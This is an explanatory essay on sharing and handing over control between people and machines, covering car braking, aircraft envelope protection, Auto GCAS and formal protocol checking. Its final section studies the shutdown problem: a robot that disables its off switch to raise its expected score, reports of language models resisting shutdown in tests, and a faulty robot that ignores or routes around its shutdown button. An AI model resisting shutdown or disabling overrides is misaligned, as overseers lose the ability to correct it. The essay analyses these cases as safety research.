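Automatic braking can never do worse than warning on this measure, because it does not depend on the driver's response. If $d$ is 0.95, $b$ is 0.99 and $w$ is 0.8, a warning prevents 75% of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. The 94% figure is optimistic because the formula assumes that the brakes always work in time.

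The computer may also intervene when nothing is wrong. If $f$ is the probability that it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, the chance of a false intervention while the driver is not braking is $f\,b$. The table shows what happens in a million moments when the driver is not braking, assuming that $f$ is 1% and that one in 10,000 of those moments is dangerous.

| | Warning | Automatic braking |
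|---|---|---|
| Dangerous moments | 100 | 100 |
| Accidents prevented | 75 | 94 |
| False interventions | 9,899 | 9,899 |

There are about 105 false interventions for each correct one, whichever system the car has. The same effect makes most drug alerts false, but here the machine acts on its mistakes. A false warning annoys the driver and may weaken their trust, while a false emergency stop may cause the car behind to hit theirs.

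Replacing the warnings with automatic braking prevents 19 more accidents but turns 9,899 false warnings into false stops, about 526 for each additional accident prevented. If one false stop in 100 caused a collision, automatic braking would cause 99 collisions to prevent 19. Automatic braking might still be worthwhile if the accidents it prevented were fatal and the ones it caused were minor. Reducing the false-detection rate to one in 10,000 would leave only about five false stops for each additional accident prevented.

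Whether a machine may act against or without the human should therefore depend on how severe the danger is, how much harm a needless intervention does and how often the machine is wrong. A braking system can limit the harm of a needless intervention by braking gently at first.

Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a computer makes fewer mistakes if it has longer to collect information, but that a late warning leaves the driver too little time to respond. Automatic braking can come later because it does not need the driver. A sensible design would warn the driver early, on fairly weak evidence, and brake later, when the evidence is much stronger. Uber's test car in Tempe neither warned its driver early nor braked automatically.

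Critics of automatic braking also worry that drivers will stop paying attention. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes how this concern led Japanese regulators at first to allow automatic braking only to make collisions less severe, not to avoid them. Inagaki thought drivers were unlikely to rely on an emergency system in this way, because it would free them for only a few seconds and they would have no time to correct it if it failed.

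That argument is plausible when the driver is otherwise controlling the car, but weaker when the car also steers and manages its own speed, because the driver then has much more to gain from looking away. Most of Volvo's drivers who crashed had expected the car to act.

### Blocking what a person is trying to do

A machine can also stop a person from making a mistake. Suppose a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer can warn the driver or resist the steering. With soft protection, the wheel becomes stiffer but the driver can overpower it. With hard protection, the computer ignores the driver's steering for a while.

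Let $a$ be the probability that the computer recognises the driver's intention and $s$ the share of drivers who give up when the wheel becomes stiffer. Then

$$P_{\text{hard}} = a\,d, \qquad P_{\text{soft}} = a\,d\,s.$$

If $a$ is 0.9, $d$ is 0.95 and $s$ is 0.9, hard protection prevents 86% of these accidents and soft protection 77%. A warning that 80% of drivers heed prevents 68%.

Warnings, a stiffened wheel and hard protection all intervene equally often when a lane change is safe. A driver can ignore a false warning or push through a stiff wheel, but hard protection prevents the lane change, which could be dangerous if the driver was swerving to avoid something the computer had missed.

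The computer may also have to infer the driver's intention, for instance from more frequent glances at the mirror. Such an inference is much less certain than detecting that nobody has pressed the brake. A mistaken guess often does no harm if the car silently stiffens the wheel, because a driver who is not turning it will not notice, whereas the driver would hear every mistaken warning sound.

Inagaki and his colleagues compared these kinds of help in a driving simulator where the computer made no errors. Some drivers disregarded warnings, so warnings prevented fewer accidents than automatic action did. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it was safer than a warning.

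From this, Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but are reluctant to let it forbid what they want to do. The computer was never wrong, so the drivers were not reacting to its mistakes. But the two situations also differed in that one involved braking and the other steering. A cleaner test would use the same control for both help and prohibition.

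Soft protection is a possible compromise, and Inagaki notes that drivers sometimes prefer it. Japan's guidelines for advanced safety vehicles likewise require that the driver be able to override an assistance system while it is acting. Soft protection stops most people who are merely inattentive and lets someone who knows something the machine does not override it, but it does little to stop a person who is confident and wrong.

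Aircraft makers have split over the same choice in protecting the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Airbus airliners since the A320 have mostly hard protection. In normal operation, the computers keep the aircraft within set limits on bank, pitch, structural load and closeness to a stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft protection. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but the pilot can still go past it by using more force.

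The case for Airbus's approach is that a pilot who has to avoid a mountain can pull the stick all the way back at once, without worrying about stalling the aircraft or overloading its wings. The case for Boeing's is that the pilot may prefer a damaged aircraft to a certain crash. Accident rates would not easily settle the question, because the two companies' aircraft differ in many other ways.

Hard protection also needs reliable data. When Air France 447 lost its airspeed readings, the computers switched to a mode without stall protection, just when the pilots needed that protection. A system that keeps intervening instead may act on false data, as the 737 MAX's software did.

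### What triggers the machine

Inagaki distinguishes three kinds of trigger for a machine that takes over by itself. The simplest is a critical event, such as an incoming missile. The Aegis defence system on warships has a mode in which an operator must press the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave too little time for that. Engineers need no information about the operator's state to use this trigger, but they have to define the event in advance, and the same event may overload one operator and leave another with attention to spare.

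A machine can instead measure the person's workload, for example from heart rate or pupil size. This method adapts to each person, but sensors can react to small, irrelevant fluctuations, and not everyone is willing to have a machine monitor them all day. The measurement may also come too late, because it detects overload only after the overload has begun.

The machine can also use a model of how the operator behaves. One kind of model compares the operator's actions with known procedures. If no procedure matches, it searches for a plan that would explain the actions given the operator's known goals, and if it finds none, it marks the actions as possible errors. Another kind detects early signs of overload, such as worse performance on a less important task, so a machine with a good model could act before performance on the main task suffers.

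High workload is a good reason for a machine to take over routine tasks but a poor reason to override someone, because a busy person may be doing exactly the right thing. A model of the person's intentions is more relevant but also riskier. A pilot improvising a response to an unforeseen fault will not match any known procedure, and the model may classify the pilot's best idea as a mistake. It is much safer to trigger an override on a physical event that nobody could want.

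### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

Hitting the ground is such an event. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of deaths among pilots of the F-16 fighter. Sharp turns can make these pilots lose consciousness, and others become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to prevent such crashes. It works as follows:

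1. The computer continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain.
2. If a collision is imminent, it prompts the pilot to act.
3. If the pilot does not respond, the computer turns the aircraft and pulls it up.
4. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the computer returns control to the pilot, as Aerospace Testing International explains.

Fighter pilots often fly low or dive on purpose, so a system that took control early to avoid the ground would obstruct them, and they might switch it off. If the system waits until the last moment, a conscious pilot who has seen the ground will normally have pulled up already, so one who hasn't is much more likely to need help. A car should brake later than it warns for the same reason.

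The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog. This makes it closer to soft than to hard protection. It can act when the pilot is unconscious and unable to object, but a conscious pilot who knows that the computer is wrong can overrule it if there is time.

Air Combat Command reports that the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, in testing that ended in 2010. The true failure rate is probably below about 0.2% if those tests were representative of real emergencies, but real emergencies are likely to be more varied. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain.

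The Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) in September 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two pilots died before the end of that year in the kind of crash the system is designed to prevent. In 2016 it rescued a pilot who had lost consciousness, its fourth confirmed save. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the video of the rescue from the cockpit display.

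The Air Force Research Laboratory now credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots, perhaps because one count is older. The saves of unconscious pilots are convincing because those pilots would almost certainly have crashed otherwise. But both organisations helped to develop the system, and their totals leave out the crashes it failed to prevent and the recoveries that weren't needed. The totals therefore show that the system saves lives, but not how often it fails in service.

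Other forces are adopting Auto GCAS. The US Navy will install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Taiwan has had to wait for Auto GCAS because its older F-16s have analogue flight controls and the system needs digital ones. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot who lost consciousness in December 2025. His aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before radio calls from another pilot woke him. A month later, another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea. One former pilot told NOWnews that earlier installation might have prevented several of Taiwan's past crashes. A former instructor warned against blaming the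 latest crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system needs data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails.

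## Returning control, avoiding rapid switching and checking the whole protocol

Auto GCAS takes control of an aircraft in an emergency and returns it once the danger has passed. In other systems, control may pass back and forth all day. A car's rules for asking its driver to take over and for resuming control may each be sensible, yet together they could cause control to switch every few seconds.

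### One model for both directions

A model of transfers in both directions has to include who has control now, how well each party would do from here, the penalty for each switch, and the chance that the person takes over unasked. Neither transfer-of-control strategies nor the rejected-takeoff model includes that chance. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) combine all four in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*. According to a companion paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), the mathematics comes from models of opponents who fight for control of a system, though here the two parties share a goal.

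Time passes in short steps, and at each step either the human or the machine has control. Each of them can do nothing or act to transfer control. If the human has control, it passes to the machine only when both act. If the machine has control, it passes to the human for certain when both act, and with probability $p$ when only the human does. The other symbols are:

- $V_H$, the expected future cost if the human has control next
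- $V_A$, the expected future cost if the machine has control next
- $h$, the cost when the human acts, such as the effort of switching attention
- $a$, the cost when the machine acts, such as the risk of a transition

While the machine has control, the expected costs are as follows.

| Human | Machine | Expected future cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Does nothing | $V_A$ |
| Tries to take over | Does nothing | $pV_H + (1-p)V_A + h$ |
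| Takes over | Requests it | $V_H + h + a$ |
| Does nothing | Requests a takeover | $V_A + a$ |

The best choice for the team is the row with the lowest cost. Let $D = V_A - V_H$, the advantage of having the human in control. An override is better than leaving the machine in control when $D > h/p$, and an agreed handover is better than an override when $D > a/(1-p)$. Overrides are therefore the best choice between those two values. This range exists only if

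$$p \ge \frac{h}{h+a}.$$

If $p$ is lower, the choice is between leaving the machine in control and agreeing on a handover. The handover is worthwhile when $D > h + a$. The table shows the three regions when $h$ is 3 and $a$ is 2.

| $p$ | Machine keeps control | Human overrides | Agreed handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $D$ below 5 | Never | $D$ above 5 |
| 0.75 | $D$ below 4 | $D$ from 4 to 8 | $D$ above 8 |
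| 0.9 | $D$ below 3.3 | $D$ from 3.3 to 20 | $D$ above 20 |

When $p$ is 0.9, the human is so likely to step in that a request is worthwhile only if the expected cost of the remaining 10% risk exceeds the request's cost of 2. For low values of $p$, the published rule differs from this table. It starts the agreed handover at $a/(1-p)$, which is 2.9 in the first row, so the team would incur a cost of 5 to gain 2.9. The paper's cost table supports the higher boundary.

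The lower boundary depends on $p$ because the model applies the cost $h$ even when the takeover does not happen. That makes sense for someone who reaches for the controls and fails, but not for someone who is looking elsewhere and never tries. If $h$ applied only when the human took over, the boundary would equal $h$ for every value of $p$.

A computer finds $V_H$ and $V_A$ by starting at the last step, where there are no later decisions, and working backwards. For systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Banik and Hovakimyan derive formulas that avoid a separate calculation for every possible state.

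They tested the rule on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target altitude. The simulated human corrected errors quickly but at a high cost, while the machine corrected them slowly at a low cost. The value of $p$ was 0.3 at first, 0.7 during the middle of the descent and 0.4 near the end. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs.

| Rule | Total cost | Switches | Time under human control |
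|---|---|---|---|
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human takes over when the error is above a fixed limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Optimal rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The optimal rule's cost was 6% lower than that of constant human control and 11% lower than that of constant machine control. (The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which do not match its results.) Bad timing is a more likely reason for the fixed limit's high cost than the unnecessary switches Banik and Hovakimyan suggest, because the fixed limit switched only half as often as the optimal rule.

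The descent lasts three seconds, about as long as an average driver takes to respond to one takeover request. No real person took part. The model has no mistaken overrides, although real people do reverse a machine's correct decisions. Both parties in the model choose what is best for the team, so a higher $p$ can never do harm.

In practice, Banik and Hovakimyan would estimate $p$ from how often the person intervenes when the machine has not asked. Someone who overrides every serious error and nothing else would have a very low $p$ if such errors were rare. They suggest alerting people whose $p$ is low, but this person doesn't need an alert. An estimate that varied with the situation would help, which they leave to future work.

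### Why control needs two thresholds

In the model, control returns from the human to the machine only if the machine's advantage is greater than $h + a$. Between that point and the one at which the human takes over, whoever has control keeps it. A similar gap in a thermostat stops the heating from switching on and off every few seconds.

Suppose the machine starts in control and each switch carries a penalty of 5. The person's advantage over the machine in each of the next ten minutes is 1, −1, 2, −2, 7, 6, −1, 1, −6 and −7, where a negative number means the machine would do better.

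| Rule | Switches | Cost of switching | Loss from having the worse party in control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the better party | 8 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Switch only for an advantage above 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Never switch | 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |

Thresholds at 5 and −5 let control change only when the benefit exceeds the switching penalty, whereas a single threshold at zero would let it change with every small fluctuation. A small advantage can still justify a switch if it lasts, since a gain of 2 per minute adds up to more than the penalty of 5 within three minutes. $V_H$ and $V_A$ therefore cover the whole future, not just the next step.

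Control can also switch back and forth when conditions are steady, because a transfer changes what the machine measures. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, describe how this might happen in a fighter aircraft. High workload triggers the automation, which soon stabilises the situation and returns control to the pilot. The effort of taking control back then raises the pilot's workload enough to trigger the automation again.

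Suppose a pilot's workload is 70 out of 100 when flying by hand and 50 with the automation on. If the automation switches on above 60 and off below 60, it will keep switching on and off. If it switches on above 65 and off below 40, it stays on until the task becomes easier. Workload then rises by 20 when the pilot takes over, but it stays below 60, so the automation doesn't switch back on. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the change in workload that the transfer causes.

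Scallen and colleagues propose a minimum time between switches within a task. This limits how often control can pass back and forth, but the switching may continue at the slower rate. The minimum also has to exempt urgent transfers, especially a person's override, because the person may have noticed a danger one second after the machine resumed control.

### Switching every 15, 30 and 60 seconds

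To test how short cycles affect people, Scallen and colleagues gave six experienced pilots three tasks on a simulator. The pilots used a stick to keep a moving cursor on a target, managed fuel levels, and watched lights and gauges. The tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, at three levels of difficulty. The automation failed 10% of the time, so the pilots had to monitor it.

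Pilots tracked best with the shortest cycle, and significantly better than with the 60-second cycle, although the researchers had expected the shortest cycle to be the most disruptive. Pilots also tended to report more time pressure and mental effort with the shortest cycle, but these differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Performance on the other two tasks did not depend on cycle length.

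In the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control, tracking was equally good in all three conditions. Short cycles therefore had an advantage only because the pilots' tracking got worse later in the longer manual periods. Short cycles may have helped simply by giving the pilots frequent rests. The tracking results do not support the abstract's conclusion that very short cycles disrupt performance, although some of the pilots' comments do. Three of the five who answered a questionnaire said they could not track at their best immediately after taking over.

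In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) studied longer periods, changing control every ten minutes while twenty-four non-pilots did similar tasks. The participants performed better with automation, at least early in the experiment, and their manual performance was no worse after the automated period than before it.

Neither experiment is good evidence that rapid switching is safe on the road. Someone who resumes a tracking task can see the whole problem on the screen, whereas a driver has to find out where the other vehicles are and what they are doing. The switches also followed a fixed schedule and did not happen during an emergency. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) says that repeated cycling is a problematic long-term strategy because of handover costs.

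### Returning control to the machine

A return to the machine needs as much care as a handover to the person. Before it resumes, the machine should check that:

- it is within its operating limits and likely to stay there
- the problem that made the person take over has gone, according to evidence that does not come from the part they overrode
- its plan and settings suit the present situation, so that a car does not speed up to an old motorway setting in a town
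- it can safely take over from the position in which the person has left the controls
- the person means to give up control

The fourth check matters because a machine's normal control rules may be designed for a normal starting point. Matni and Oishi, in *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control*, model an aircraft like the one that crashed at Nagoya, with its stabilizer far out of position. In their model, the automation restores normal flight by first bringing the aircraft into level flight, then gradually moving the stabilizer back while the elevator compensates.

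The exchange that pilots use also works for returning control to the car. The driver presses a button and lets go only after the car confirms that it has control. If the car cannot resume, it has to signal this unmistakably, because a driver who takes silence for agreement may leave nobody steering. The confirmation should also specify which tasks the car has taken over. De Winter and colleagues cite evidence that drivers struggle to tell which of a car's systems are active. They add that this confusion is more likely when a machine has many modes and can change between them by itself, which is a reason not to let it resume without the driver's approval.

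### Sharing control instead of switching it

Shared control needs no switching threshold. In the debate among de Winter and colleagues, Abbink argues for shared control because it lets the driver feel what the automation is about to do and where its limits are, and resist it without switching it off.

He cites a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008) in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who shared control with the automation stayed on the road, while all those who had left the steering to it drove off the road. De Winter replies that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare.

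De Winter also objects that a driver who shares control can spoil a correct manoeuvre. He combines results from a simulator study of emergency steering with an assumption that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, there would then be 10 collisions if the automation steered alone, 55 if it shared control and guided the driver strongly, and 228 if it guided the driver weakly. He says automation alone would still have fewer collisions if it were right only 75% of the time.

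Shared steering has small benefits in ordinary driving. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with shared steering and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106 km/h. Sharing also creates new conflicts, for instance when the car starts to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane. Sometimes the force may be too weak to feel, so the driver cannot tell whether the system is on.

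Petermeijer, the third participant, reports a test-track comparison in which the automation steered close past a parked car. Drivers who traded control with the automation switched it off by taking over. Those who shared control corrected its path and felt the wheel push back, but they preferred sharing control. Petermeijer would keep trading to simple environments because the car can give long notice of a handover there, whereas nobody can predict how much notice there will be in a city.

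That makes sense for one driver in one car. But as Banik and Hovakimyan point out, combining human and machine inputs requires the person to contribute continuously, so it would not suit a remote assistant who supports 40 vehicles.

### Checking a protocol as a state machine

Tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. Formal verification uses mathematics to check every situation that a model allows. Engineers can model a protocol as a state machine, which is a list of states and the events that lead from one to another. A simple version for a level 3 car might have five states.

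| State | Who is driving | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | Car | The car reaches a limit and requests a takeover, or the driver overrides it |
| Request | Car | The driver takes over, or ten seconds pass and the fallback begins |
| Manual | Driver | The driver asks the car to resume, and the car accepts or refuses |
| Fallback | Car | The driver takes over, or the car stops |
| Stopped | Nobody | The driver restarts the car |

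To detect confusion, the model also has to record whom the software treats as the driver and whom the person believes to be driving. A program called a model checker then explores every state that the system can reach, through every possible order of events. It can check properties such as these:

- Whenever the car is moving, somebody is controlling it.
- The software never treats the person as the driver while the person believes that the car is driving.
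- Every request ends in a takeover or the fallback.

If a property fails, the checker gives the sequence of events that led to the failure. For example, the car might mistake a hand resting on the wheel for a takeover and release control without the driver noticing. If the engineer's model assumes that people touch the wheel only when they mean to drive, the checker won't find this sequence and the protocol will pass.

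The third property depends much less on the driver, because the timer starts the fallback whatever they do. Its proof assumes only that the timer and fallback work.

Engineers can also assign probabilities to the person's actions and calculate how often the fallback will be needed. One model might give a driver who has not yet responded a 30% chance of taking over in each second. Another might assume that one driver in 50 is asleep or ill and never responds, while the others behave as in the first model.

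| Time budget | Fallback needed if every driver can respond | Fallback needed if one in 50 cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 20 seconds | 0.08% | 2.1% |

Doubling the time budget makes the fallback less frequent by a factor of about 35 in the first model but only about 2 in the second. Both calculations are correct, and data on alert drivers could not show which model to use.

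The person's behaviour may also depend on the protocol. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, imagines a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead because of roadworks. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." This may mean that the driver understands the scene, or only that the driver is cooperating. A model based on drivers' spontaneous glances may not apply to glances that the car has asked for. Feng recommends testing such models on new ways of interacting with drivers as well as on new drivers. The conversation also takes time, so safety constraints on the car's movement have to hold throughout it.

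### Computing a protocol instead of checking one

In synthesis, the engineer provides a model of the machine, its surroundings and the person, along with the properties the protocol must have, and an algorithm searches for a protocol that has them. Feng and Ufuk Topcu have worked on synthesis for systems with human operators. The approach can build on the Markov decision processes used to plan Friday's requests, with safety requirements added.

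Suppose a system is required to let no more than 1% of requests end in the fallback. A time budget of 13 seconds is enough in the first model above, but no time budget is enough in the second, because 2% of drivers never respond. In that case, the algorithm can meet the requirement only if the engineer gives it another option, such as driving on to the next service area. Feng argues that a car should plan its messages and movements together, including how long it can wait and what it will do if the answer is unclear or never comes.

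Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, considers machines that need a person's help to finish a task. Such a machine is in a "live" state if it can still reach its goal, with help if necessary, and at a dead end if it cannot. A Mars rover that has stopped to wait for instructions is in a live state if its battery is charged, but at a dead end if the battery is flat and it cannot recharge. Zilberstein suggests that planning should first keep the machine in a live state and only then look for the most efficient way to reach the goal. He hypothesizes that a fairly small plan will often be enough to guarantee that the machine stays in a live state.

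He calls a system "strong" if its plans take account of human help and it always stays in a safe state, assuming a model in which people eventually act. To be strong under a realistic model, the system must tolerate delays and errors, for instance by waiting safely or by blocking human actions that lead to a dead end. Whether a system counts as strong also depends on what its designer counts as safe. The Waymo cars that stopped during the San Francisco power cut could wait for an answer, but one was blocking a fire engine.

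### Proofs about a pilot and an autopilot

Reachability analysis includes speed, height and momentum, which a state machine with five states leaves out. It starts from the limits that a vehicle must not exceed and works backwards to find every condition from which the vehicle can stay within them. Matni and Oishi applied it to the conflict between pilot and autopilot at Nagoya.

The analysis needs an assumption about what the pilot will do. Treating the pilot as an unlimited source of disturbance would be safe but useless. In an earlier study of landings that pilots might have to abandon, this approach would have recommended never attempting to land. Matni and Oishi therefore calculate three sets of conditions:

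- In the "safe" set, the aircraft stays within its limits even if the pilot makes the worst possible inputs, up to 25% of the full range.
- In the "marginally safe" set, it stays within them if the pilot does nothing.
- In the "recoverably safe" set, it stays within them if the pilot flies perfectly.

Each set contains the one before it. In the reconstruction, the aircraft is in the safe set while the pilot and the autopilot push against each other. When the crew disconnects the autopilot, the stabilizer stays where it was, and the aircraft is suddenly only marginally safe. With the stabilizer in that position, no speed of rotation or angle of flight would put the aircraft in the safe set. The crew then tries to climb, which takes the aircraft through the recoverably safe set and into a stall.

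The model reproduces the accident only roughly, since it uses simplified equations and aerodynamic data from a different airliner, the DC-8. The 25% limit is also an estimate, and Matni and Oishi cite no measurements of pilots to support it. A higher limit would make the safe set smaller, even for the same aircraft.

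## Whether a goal-directed machine will accept being overridden

The state machine for a level 3 car depends on the car giving up control when the driver overrides it. Engineers can program that rule directly. The rule is less reliable in a machine that works out for itself how to reach a goal, because stopping the machine usually leaves it further from that goal.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if someone switches it off first, and there is a 30% chance that someone will. Its expected score is 7. If disabling the switch loses it 1 point, doing so raises its expected score to 9. A robot that always chooses the action with the highest expected score will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself. When researchers say that such a machine "prefers" an action, they mean only that the action has a higher expected score.

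Whether a goal-directed machine will resist being overridden depends on its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a machine may have several goals, one of which may be to respect people's wishes. Resisting would then conflict with that goal, and whether the machine resisted would depend on how much weight it gave each one. Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, but Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show that they would do so when resisting would cause a catastrophe.

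### Machines that learn from interruptions

A machine that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without any planning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to keep it dry, so it gets no reward. The average reward for carrying boxes falls to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person didn't intend to teach it that.

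Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of its task. During the interruption, the robot follows a substitute rule, such as stopping all movement. They call a learning method safely interruptible if the robot eventually learns to act as well as it could if it were never interrupted again. This must hold for any trigger and any substitute rule, even as the chance that an interruption takes effect rises towards 100%.

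Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on this. Both keep a table $Q$ of how valuable each action is in each situation. After every step, they move the value of the last action towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the action the machine takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

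In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5. A machine can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 in total, or go somewhere else and earn 1 per step, worth 2. If people interrupt it there at least half the time, and it earns nothing when interrupted, going is worth at most 1.75 with the interruptions counted. Sarsa counts them and learns to stay away, while Q-learning ignores them and keeps going. Sarsa also becomes safe with a small change, in which the update after an interruption uses an action that the machine's own rule would have chosen.

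The proof for Q-learning describes what happens after unlimited experience. It assumes that the machine can get from any situation to any other, so it never has an irreversible accident, and that it tries every action in every situation infinitely often. Interruptions that always worked could prevent this exploration, so some of them have to fail at first. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance that pressing the button works after $t$ steps is $1 - c/\log t$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1, the button works 86% of the time after 1,000 steps and 93% after a million, and reaching 99% takes more than $10^{43}$ steps. A smaller $c$ makes the button reliable sooner but allows less exploration.

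The proof also doesn't specify how many steps it takes for the machine to stop avoiding interruptions. It therefore guarantees little about the early period, when the machine makes the most mistakes and people most need the button. Orseau and Armstrong say they don't know whether every learning method can be made safe so easily.

Even in the limit, safe interruptibility means that the warehouse robot will keep going out in the rain and somebody will have to keep fetching it. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the robot's rewards are correct, in which case it has nothing to learn from an interruption. But people often override a machine because its goal is wrong, and then the machine should learn from the override.

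### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the override as information. Its robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act without allowing the person to stop it, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for an errorless person is never worse than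 the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Waiting benefits the robot because the person's choice is linked to the value of the action. If the switch were triggered at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

People do make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth

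$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e.$$

This falls below 2 when $e$ is above 0.4, and the robot then chooses to act alone. The result matches the expected-cost rule for asking when a question carries no penalty. The robot has a 40% chance of being wrong, so it should defer to anyone who is wrong less often. A more confident robot would defer only to someone with a much lower error rate.

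| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for an errorless person | Highest error rate at which it still defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

As a robot learns what people want, it has less reason to accept an override. This is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the same reasoning would let a robot that is 99% confident ignore an adult who is right 98% of the time, even though the robot's confidence may be unjustified.

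In their own model, the person errs mostly when little is at stake, which does less harm than erring at a constant rate. This assumption is optimistic, because people also err when much is at stake, as some of Volvo's test drivers did. The game also assumes that consulting the person has no downside and that the robot has no other way to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself.

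### When the machine's model is wrong

Deferring to a person helps only if the machine draws the right conclusion from what the person does. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make it draw the wrong one. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game. In the paper's example, an action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the person, where $\theta$ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A correctly programmed robot learns about $\theta$ from the person's instructions, but there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus.

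The faulty robot values the action at 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and at 54 if $\theta$ is 1. Both values are higher than the value of switching off, so no instruction can change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the person loses 50. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. A shutdown button that the robot may choose to obey does not help, because the faulty robot ignores it.

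If engineers program the robot to obey the button whatever it calculates, the person can get an average of 0.9 with suitable instructions. This works because the button does not depend on the robot's faulty calculation, just as an override on an aircraft should not depend on the sensor that has failed. But the robot also chooses how to get to its goal, and the faulty robot will choose a route on which the button does not work if there is one.

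One reply is that the robot should also be uncertain about its own formula. Carey answers that no practical program can consider every possible error, so engineers must use approximations, which may contain their own errors. The theorems about the off-switch game remain correct, but a shutdown button is mainly for situations where their assumptions have failed.

### When neither side knows everything

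The original game also assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that will delete some files for a user. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

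| Value of running the code | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

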